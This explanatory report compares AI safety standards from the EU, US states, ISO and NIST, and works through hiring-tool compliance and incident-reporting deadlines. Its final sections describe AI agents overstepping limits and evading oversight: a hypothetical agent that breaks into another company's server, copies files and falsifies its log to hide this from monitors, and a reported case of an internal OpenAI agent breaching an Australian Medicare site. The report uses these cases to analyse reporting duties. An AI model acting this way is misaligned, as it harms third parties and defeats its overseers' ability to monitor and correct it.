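# What AI developers should do when safety standards from different bodies conflict

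## Who sets AI safety standards, and when two of them conflict

An AI safety standard is a written statement of how a developer should test, secure, document or release an AI system. Legislatures put some of these standards into statute. Standards organisations, government agencies, researchers and the developers themselves write the rest, most of which carry no legal penalty. A company that trains one of the largest models and offers it in both Europe and the United States faces standards from all of these sources. These standards mostly overlap, so one piece of work can satisfy several. Sometimes they diverge, and occasionally a developer cannot obey one without breaking another. When two standards diverge, what the developer should do depends on how much legal force each has and whether it can satisfy both.

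### The standards in order of legal force

Statutes come first, and the broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. That part binds any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

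Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the thresholds as 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Above the higher threshold, a provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical intrusion.

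The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require mitigations and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool and reserves the formal powers for cases where those fail. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

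The United States has no comparable federal statute, and the Trump administration wants Congress to pre-empt state laws on the subject, replacing them with a light federal one. Meanwhile, three states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. All three require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from one Illinois addition. That addition requires each developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway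 and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). New York has the same maximum penalties, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, these sums are small compared with 3 percent of turnover.

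The EU Code of Practice carries the next most weight. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 to fill in what the Act's broad wording leaves open. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission, though Meta announced that it would not. A company that doesn't sign breaks no law by staying out, but it must still comply with the Act and make its own case that it does.

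The Code's safety and security chapter is more specific than anything in the American statutes. A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable risk tiers in advance and may release a model only if every systemic risk falls within the level that the company itself has defined as acceptable. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still conclude that they fell short of the Act. CSET describes this benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but the Act reserves that term for harmonised standards, a kind of technical standard. A sensible company also reads the Commission's guidelines on the Act's terms as closely as the statute, because they guide enforcement even though they are not legally binding,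 as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported.

Committees of experts write technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the international ones, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. These standards are not binding by themselves, and a developer that ignores them mainly risks losing customers who require a certificate. EU law gives extra weight to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to support a particular law. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, does not have this status, but CEN and CENELEC drew up EN 18286,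 on quality management, to obtain it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It organizes the work under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage), and NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary, but they can still acquire legal relevance indirectly, because SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how its own framework takes account of national and international standards. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release under voluntary agreements with companies.

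Developers write their own frontier safety policies, which state the severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed commitments to work this way and to withhold models whose risks they judge unacceptable. A company that broke its own policy used to risk only its reputation, but the state laws now require covered developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company's own policy can therefore have more legal force than an international standard.

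Academic and nonprofit recommendations come last. They are not binding, and a developer that ignores them risks at most a bad grade in a public ranking. But the people who write them often have influence in other ways. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who argued that companies should not "grade their own homework", chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code.

### Where the frameworks agree and differ

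The fullest comparison of these instruments is *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers nine: the three state laws, bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, California's vetoed SB 1047, the Code's safety and security chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a model transparency law proposed by the developer Anthropic. Four measures appear in all nine: the developer adopts a safety framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds.

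That agreement is real, but the nine frameworks are not nine independent judgements. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft them. Bengio backed SB 1047 before working on the Code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the report that California commissioned after the veto. Later state bills also dropped their most contested provisions and drew closer to SB 53. The shared core is roughly what industry would accept, and CSIS calls it a minimum common denominator.

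The differences lie in which companies, models and harms each framework covers.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Model providers; light transparency duties for companies that retrain a model | Model developers; Illinois adds duties for the outside auditor |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations for the heaviest duties; the AI Office can also designate smaller models | In California and New York, 10^26 operations and developer revenue of at least $500 million |
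| Risks | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Includes a single death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, serious damage to property or the environment | More than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage |

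The European threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models than the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that three models exceeded 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. Those fifteen or so models are subject to the full European duties but fall below the threshold in the two states.

The contrast in the scale of harm is somewhat overstated. The American figures define the catastrophic risks that a developer's framework must address, while the European list defines the serious incidents that a provider must report after they happen. The EU covers more kinds of harm, but a single death there triggers a report and does not make a model's risk "systemic".

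The frameworks also differ on outside review. Illinois requires an independent audit of compliance, while California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside reviewers. The Code calls for independent evaluation of the model itself, unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. None of these provisions forbids what another requires, so a developer can meet them all by commissioning both an audit and an independent evaluation and disclosing that it used outside reviewers.

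### Duplication, gap, tension and strict conflict

People in the field use "conflict" loosely for several situations. One is duplication, where two standards require the same thing and the developer's only burden is doing or filing it twice. The three state laws are largely of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, which fits the duties they impose, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, which fits the paperwork.

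A gap exists where one standard covers a model, risk or company that another leaves out. For example, the Code requires developers to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, and the state laws do not. A developer can comply with all of them by following the standard that covers more. No statute settles the policy question of whether it should extend the European assessment to models it offers only in America.

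Two rules are in tension when a developer can obey both, but the more it does to serve the aim of one, the less it serves the aim of the other. For example, one rule may require the developer to be open about a model's weaknesses, while another requires it to keep the model secure. A short public summary may satisfy both, but every added detail helps attackers as well as outside researchers. In a strict conflict, the developer cannot obey either rule without breaking the other.

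Under the joint-compliance test, two rules are in strict conflict if a developer could satisfy each on its own but no available course of action satisfies both. If at least one available action satisfies both, joint compliance is possible.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. These deadlines differ but don't conflict, because a report filed within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline. So a developer can follow the shorter one, though it has to work faster and its first report may contain less information.

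Suppose one authority orders a developer to publish a safety test and another orders it not to. The developer cannot obey both, however much effort or money it spends.

Real rules are rarely this simple. If the first authority accepts a redacted version and the second objects only to the dangerous passages, publishing a redacted version satisfies both. *Norm Conflict in International Law* (Milanović, 2009) distinguishes apparent conflicts, which a reasonable interpretation can resolve, from genuine conflicts, where no reasonable interpretation reconciles the rules and one has to yield. Courts strongly prefer to find that a conflict is only apparent, so a developer should check both texts for exceptions and ask both authorities what they will accept before declaring that it cannot comply with both.

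Applying the test requires looking at the facts as well as the wording. The Lieber Institute's *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* gives an example from the law of war. Rules on when a state may use force contain prohibitions, and rules on how to fight contain commands. The two contradict each other on paper, but few lawyers see a conflict because each body of law has its own role. Conversely, a duty to publish test results and a ban on spreading weapons information look compatible, but they conflict when a test yields weapons information.

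### Narrow and broad definitions in legal theory

International lawyers have argued about the definition of conflict for decades because treaties, like AI standards, come from many authors, with nobody in charge of making them consistent. A narrow definition goes back to a 1953 article by Wilfred Jenks. As Borgen (2005) summarises it in *Resolving Treaty Conflicts*, a conflict in the strict sense arises when a party to two treaties cannot meet its obligations under both at the same time. Borgen's example is a state that promises one trading partner terms as good as anyone's, then joins a regional bloc whose members must give their best terms only to each other.

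Joost Pauwelyn proposed a broader definition in a 2003 book on the law of the World Trade Organization. As Milanović quotes it, two norms conflict if one "constitutes, has led to, or may lead to, a breach of" the other. Unlike Jenks's definition, this covers cases where one rule permits what another prohibits. If one rule in the example instead allowed the developer to publish the test and the other prohibited it, Jenks would see no conflict, since the developer could comply with both by not publishing. Under Pauwelyn's definition the rules would conflict, because using the permission would breach the prohibition.

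Milanović, following Pauwelyn, defends the broad view by arguing that avoiding a conflict, for example through silence, does not mean there was no conflict, and that forcing someone to give up a right can frustrate a permissive rule as thoroughly as an obligatory one. In the long dispute between the EU and the United States over genetically modified crops, the EU relied on a right to restrict imports under one treaty, and the United States accused it of evading its duties under another. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should we call a lawyer?* (2015) observes that this would not be a conflict under Jenks's narrow definition, because the EU could have given up its right.

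Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory*, also argues against the narrow definition of conflict, under which a permission can never conflict with a prohibition. Lawyers have rules for breaking ties, such as preferring the later or more specific law, but these apply only once someone has found a conflict. Under the narrow definition, the prohibition therefore wins by default, even where lawmakers meant the permission as an exception to it. For example, if a new statute expressly permitted developers to share dangerous test results with government evaluators, a cautious developer would still withhold them because of an old, general secrecy law, and the new statute would have no effect. Vranes therefore prefers a test introduced by the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, under which two norms conflict if obeying or applying one would or might violate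 the other.

This is a strong objection to using the narrow definition as a theory of law, but a weaker one to using it as a first step in compliance. A developer needs to know whether it can avoid breaking any rule, and Jenks's definition is a test for that. Most of the cases that the broad definition adds can still be counted as tensions, where silence obeys both rules but defeats the purpose of the permission. Borgen similarly allows for a wider sense of treaty conflict, in which one treaty frustrates the purpose of another. If the permission exists for safety reasons, the developer should press for a ruling on which law prevails before settling for silence.

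Political scientist Lea Wisken's blog post on the crops dispute suggests a different definition, in which a conflict exists when states actually disagree over which rule prevails. That definition suits the study of international politics but is less helpful to a company that has to decide before anyone has complained.

Permissions also complicate the joint-compliance test. No law compels a company to offer its model in Europe, and a company that stays away escapes the AI Act's duties for model providers. If withdrawal counted as an available action, the test would find almost no conflicts between jurisdictions. The test is more informative if it assumes that the model is offered in both places and checks whether the developer can obey both rules. Sometimes the developer can do this by acting differently in each place, for instance by giving users separate notices. Rules about the model itself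 leave less room for that. CSET considers it unlikely that providers will train different models for different jurisdictions, given what a model above 10^25 operations costs, so one jurisdiction's rule on how to train a model tends to govern that model everywhere.

When the test fails, the developer's options depend on whether the standards are legally binding. Legal theorists wrote their definitions for binding rules, and a conflict between a statute and a voluntary framework is easier to resolve. The developer can drop the voluntary standard without penalty, though it may owe customers or the public an explanation. Conflicts between two binding rules are harder. The usual tie-breakers prefer the higher law, the later one or the more specific one, but Michaels and Pauwelyn (2012) point out in *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws?* that these work smoothly only within a single legal system.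 California and the European Union have separate legal systems, so the tie-breakers don't work smoothly when their rules conflict.

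## An international certificate that does not satisfy European law

Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A company can hold this certificate and still break the EU AI Act. The certificate covers how the company runs its AI work, while the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system the company sells. The two also use different definitions of risk.

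Software that ranks job applicants is a useful test case, because the Act includes employment in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses.

### One hiring tool under three frameworks

Suppose a company develops a tool that scores job applications and sells it to employers in the United States and the EU. To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company sets up a management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records it uses to control its AI work. It assesses its risks, decides which of the standard's 38 controls apply, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An accredited body then audits the system. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a check every year (Dhiman, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026).

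The auditor assesses the management system, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The auditor may look at the hiring tool's records as examples, but the certificate does not confirm that the tool treats applicants fairly.

Under the NIST framework, the company would map where employers use the tool and on whom, measure how well the tool works, manage the problems it finds, and govern the process by assigning responsibility for each part. NIST issues no certificate, so a company that claims to follow the framework is vouching for itself.

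The AI Act applies to the tool. Before selling it in the EU, the company must have a risk-management system for it, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for employers and a means of human oversight. The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The company checks all this in a conformity assessment and keeps monitoring the tool after sale. If it sells ten high-risk tools, it must do this for each one, though one management-system certificate could cover them all.

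The tool is high-risk because of its purpose, even if the company has measured a low error rate. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not systems that profile people, as a tool for scoring applicants does.

The certificate is more demanding than the law in one respect. It requires an outside body to audit the management system, whereas the Act lets the developer of a hiring tool carry out the conformity assessment itself. An authority might not examine that assessment until an applicant complains.

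### Two definitions of risk

The ISO standards on risk are based on ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, such as sales, reputation or staying within the law. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this approach to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 builds it into the management system. The AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its high-risk rules concern harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls the differences between managing these two kinds of risk "fundamental".

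Suppose the company's tests show that the hiring tool marks down applicants who have taken career breaks. Most of these applicants are women, and about 300 qualified women a year miss an interview as a result. Rejected applicants rarely learn why, so the company expects few complaints and puts the likely cost of legal claims at €50,000 a year. Retraining the tool would cost €400,000. Management has already decided to tolerate expected losses of up to €100,000 a year from any one risk, so it accepts this one, records the decision and sets a date to review it. An auditor who checks whether the company followed its own process could pass the company.

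Under the Act, the company has to start from the harm to the 300 women. Losing a fair chance at a job because of one's sex harms a fundamental right, and the company's legal costs don't measure how serious that harm is. Article 9 requires developers to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Retraining is feasible here, so the company cannot just accept the problem. Article 10 also requires it to look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them.

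Conversely, a server failure in the busiest hiring month might be the most serious risk in the company's register, yet it would hardly matter under the Act if applicants could apply a day later.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society, and the company can make fair treatment one of its objectives. The standard does not push the company towards the wrong decision, but it lets the company decide how much risk to accept, whereas the Act limits that risk.

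### How EN 18286 became a harmonised standard

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the Commission wanted a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. Some lawyers had expected Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a route to compliance. In January 2024, DLA Piper (2024) told clients that it would probably become a harmonised standard.

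Article 40 of the Act sets out what a harmonised standard does. The Commission starts the process by requesting standards, and in May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for them in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and quality management. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies, while Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft. The European trade union confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that in 2024 the committee declined to develop the risk-management standard jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context", and started its own standard on quality management.

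That project became EN 18286. After public consultation on the draft, the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June. Some sources give a July date, which refers to a later step. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records the standard's adoption on 12 July, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication at the end of that month.

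EN 18286 still had no special legal effect at that point, because the Commission first had to check it against the Act and cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission did so on 14 October 2026. A week later, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the Act, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026).

The citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a developer follows the standard, an authority that suspects a breach has to prove it. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Annex ZA of EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to those requirements, as the law firm CMS explained when the draft came out.

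The wording of Article 40 leaves some doubt about whether the presumption covers quality management. The text passed in 2024, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, while Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. CMS expected the presumption to cover everything in Annex ZA, but a cautious developer would read both the annex and the Commission's decision before relying on the presumption.

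For the hiring tool, a bigger limitation is that EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. In October 2026 the committee was still developing the standards on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A company that finds the bias against women with career breaks therefore has no harmonised standard for how much of that bias it must remove, and has to interpret Articles 9 and 10 itself.

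Buyers can also misread the "EN" prefix. The European standards bodies are adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh lists the draft as *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Even with the prefix, the standard would give no presumption of conformity unless the Commission also cited it.

Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard for their duties. Article 40 allows for such standards, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any and was pointing developers to the EU Code of Practice. If the company builds its hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, it can use EN 18286 for the tool but will need the Code, or its own evidence, for the model.

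A presumption of conformity determines who has to prove what, but it is only as good a guide to safety as the standard behind it. Gornet (2025) interviewed members of JTC 21 for the thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* and argued that large multinational companies have too much influence in the standards bodies. Gornet also warned that these bodies avoid hard ethical choices by keeping their standards general, which leaves developers with the same broad principles they started from. The thesis is weak evidence about EN 18286 because it was finished more than a year before the vote on that standard and was mainly about a different one.

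The concern about who writes the rules has persisted, though. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) said it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce and could only decide whether to endorse a finished standard. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

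### What Article 17 requires that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a documented quality management system, according to the European Commission's *Article 17* page. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will find much of this familiar because it already has procedures for development, testing, data, records and staff responsibilities. The requirements that differ are mostly those that refer to the Act's own procedures.

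| Article 17 | Closest counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and control of changes to the system | A general duty to take legal requirements into account |
| A record of the means used to comply where the company does not fully apply harmonised standards | None |
| A risk-management system under Article 9, aimed at harm to people | Risk assessment against the organisation's objectives, plus an impact assessment |
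| Monitoring of each high-risk system after sale, in the form the Act prescribes | General controls on operating AI systems, and reviews of the management system |
| Reports of serious incidents to the authorities | Correction of faults, and a plan for telling users about incidents |
| Procedures for dealing with regulators and notified bodies (assessors that governments designate) | General rules on communication |

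A company can add most of these to an existing management system by writing new procedures. Risk management takes more work because the company has to change its criteria for accepting a risk. The hiring-tool company could keep its register and review dates, but it could no longer use the €100,000 threshold to justify leaving the bias in place.

ISO/IEC 42001 also has requirements that the Act lacks. For example, the law firm Freshfields pointed out that the standard requires top management to establish an AI policy suited to the organisation's purpose.

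### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties for hiring tools and other Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission had wanted the supporting standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By that autumn, companies had less than a year to prepare and still had no harmonised standard to follow.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the high-risk duties would start only after the standards or other specifications were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems. A delay in a standards committee could therefore have delayed those duties.

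The final regulation instead sets fixed dates, which will hold even if the remaining standards are late again. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The delay had a reasonable purpose. Small companies in particular would have struggled to turn phrases like "appropriate" accuracy into tests, and different companies would have reached different answers. But no company needs a harmonised standard to comply. The European Commission described standards as "one way to comply" in slides it presented in 2024, and a company can make its own case under Articles 9 to 15. The delay leaves people such as the women in the example without the Act's protection for another 16 months, although existing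 laws against discrimination still apply to employers.

The company can use the postponement to fix the tool. If it waits for the risk-management standard before testing for bias, it may not have enough time left to retrain the tool.

### The case for building on ISO/IEC 42001 anyway

Dhiman argues in an August 2026 paper that a company can serve all three frameworks with one control register. This is a list of specific safeguards, or controls, such as testing a tool for bias before each release. Each control is linked to the ISO clause, the NIST outcome and the article of the Act that it serves, and to the evidence that the company carried it out. For the hiring tool, one bias test could support the data requirements in Article 10, NIST's "measure" function and the ISO controls on data, so the company would run the test and file the report only once.

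Dhiman sets out four steps. The company lists all its AI systems and records how the Act classifies each one. It then draws up controls for each level of legal risk, decides what evidence each control should produce, and keeps the list up to date as the systems and laws change. Dhiman recommends starting with the ISO management system as the overall structure, using NIST's functions to assess risk, and treating the Act's requirements as the minimum.

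The register also records three separate assessments of risk. The hiring tool might be high-risk in law, moderately risky by measurement and acceptable to the company's management at the same time. Dhiman says a favourable internal result must never override the legal one. By following this rule, the company would have caught the mistake in the career-break example, where management treated its own assessment as final.

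Dhiman reached these results by reading the official texts and earlier comparisons, sorting their requirements into categories and matching them across the frameworks. This method can show where the texts overlap. The two worked examples, a tool for reading medical scans and a credit-scoring system, show that the scheme can describe realistic products. But Dhiman did not try the register in a company, so the paper has no data on how much duplicate work the register saves or how many gaps it misses. Dhiman proposes a future trial comparing it with separate compliance programmes. The paper also cannot show that a certification auditor or a European authority would accept the shared evidence.

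Sorting texts into categories also depends on judgement. One of the paper's tables lists the NIST framework's subject as the risk-management function, and another lists it as the AI system in its social context. Another researcher might match the requirements differently, so a company should check each match against the original texts before relying on it.

Even so, the basic argument is sound. The JRC brief said clearly that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act, but it still found some clauses relevant and suggested that a European standard could refer to them. ISO/IEC 42001 also shares its structure with older ISO standards on information security and quality, so a company that follows those already has part of the system in place. Legislatures outside Europe can also give it legal weight. Colorado's original AI law recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for a legal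 defence, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

The citation of EN 18286 weakens one part of Dhiman's advice, which predates it. A company that sells high-risk systems mainly in Europe and has no certificate yet would now do better to start with EN 18286 and add ISO/IEC 42001 if its customers want it. A company that already has the certificate should keep its management system and add what Article 17 requires.

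### A gap, with no strict conflict

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act pass the joint-compliance test. The hiring-tool company can retrain its tool, meet Articles 9 to 17 and keep its certificate, because the ISO standard lets it set stricter limits on risk than it would on financial grounds. The NIST framework doesn't prevent this either. This is a gap, because the Act sets requirements on matters that the other two leave open.

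Pauwelyn's broader definition of conflict does not change the answer. The ISO standard allows the company to accept bias that the Act prohibits, but no legislature gave companies a right to tolerate discrimination up to a certain cost, so the company loses only money by following the stricter rule.

A company, or an employer that buys from it, may mistake the certificate for proof of legal compliance. Dhiman calls this a "category error with liability consequences". An employer choosing a hiring tool for use in Europe should ask for the tool's own conformity documents and bias tests as well as the vendor's certificate.

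## Incident reports with different definitions and deadlines

The developer of a frontier model may have to file several reports on the same incident. The EU Code, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all call for incident reports, but they differ on which events count, who receives the report and how soon. The European and Californian rules already apply, and those of New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027.

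### What counts as an incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025) sets a reporting deadline for each of these harms. It also sets one for serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not in the Act's definition. These include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself.

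The extra category creates some doubt, because the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. A company could argue that a breach that causes none of the listed harms is not a serious incident. Latham & Watkins listed the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves open. But the drafters probably would not have given breaches their own deadline if they wanted reports only of those that also killed someone or damaged property. A signatory should assume that it has to report breaches even when they cause none of the listed harms.

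The American states use a narrower term, "critical safety incident". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds, and Davis Wright Tremaine found that its definitions closely track those of California and New York:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
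- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, only deception can trigger a report.

### Who must be told, and when the clock starts

| | Who receives the report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
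|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
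| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

A company that has not signed the Code still has to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act does not set a deadline in days.

The reporting deadlines can start days apart. Engineers who see strange traffic leaving a test environment might suspect their model within an hour, be fairly sure after a day and need a week to confirm what it did. In Illinois, the deadline starts running when they have grounds to be fairly sure. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a formal determination can also start it, but a developer can't safely wait for one if it learned the facts earlier. The Code also covers cases where the developer only suspects, "with reasonable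 likelihood", that its model caused the harm.

California leaves the most room for delay. Its statute, as the legal database CounselStack reproduces it, gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, but the reporting section does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it confirmed the facts. The Code's reporting deadlines are probably in calendar days, since the same chapter specifies "business days" for other deadlines.

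All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report then goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network and could shut down its ventilators. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply until someone has been hurt, unless the agent also deceived its developer. A sensible company would report the break-in without waiting for an injury, but the rule wouldn't require it to.

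### One intrusion on a timeline

Suppose that in February 2027, when all four sets of rules apply, a developer has signed the Code and runs an agent on a model above every compute threshold. On day 0 an engineer learns from the logs that the agent entered another company's server during an internal task. On day 3 the developer confirms a serious breach in which the agent copied confidential design files. Nobody was hurt, and the financial loss is small.

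The European report is due on day 5, because the developer knew on day 0 that its model was involved. The developer should file by then, even though it could argue that it learned of a *serious* breach only on day 3 and so has until day 8. If that argument failed, the report would be late. If it files on day 5, it must send the AI Office an update by day 33 and another every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If it has repaired the harm and dealt with the underlying risk by day 40, its final report is due by day 100.

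No state report is due. The agent carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the ways a catastrophe can occur under the state laws, but the harm is far too small to count as one.

Now suppose the investigators also find that the agent altered its activity log to hide the intrusion from the developer's monitors. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this behaviour, and the investigators conclude that it materially increases catastrophic risk. These findings make the event a critical safety incident in all three states, and the due dates depend on when the developer had the evidence.

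| First report due | Files copied, no deception | Deception found on day 3 | Deception already evident on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Day 5 | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| New York and Illinois | None | Day 6 | Day 3 |
| California | None | Day 18 | Day 15 |

In the last column, a developer that waited for its day 3 confirmation before starting the paperwork would have used all 72 hours.

A developer can meet all four regimes' deadlines by filing every report by the earliest due date, so the regimes pass the joint-compliance test. But it has to compare the due dates rather than the lengths of the deadlines. When the deception comes to light on day 3, the five-day European report is due a day before the 72-hour ones. The developer also has to report to each authority separately, since filing with the European authority doesn't satisfy New York's requirement.

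### The Medicare portal breach of June 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which based its timeline on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had been researching medical spending and had already tried to get non-public data from another agency and failed. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the site, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

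OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day during a daily inbox check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. So OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

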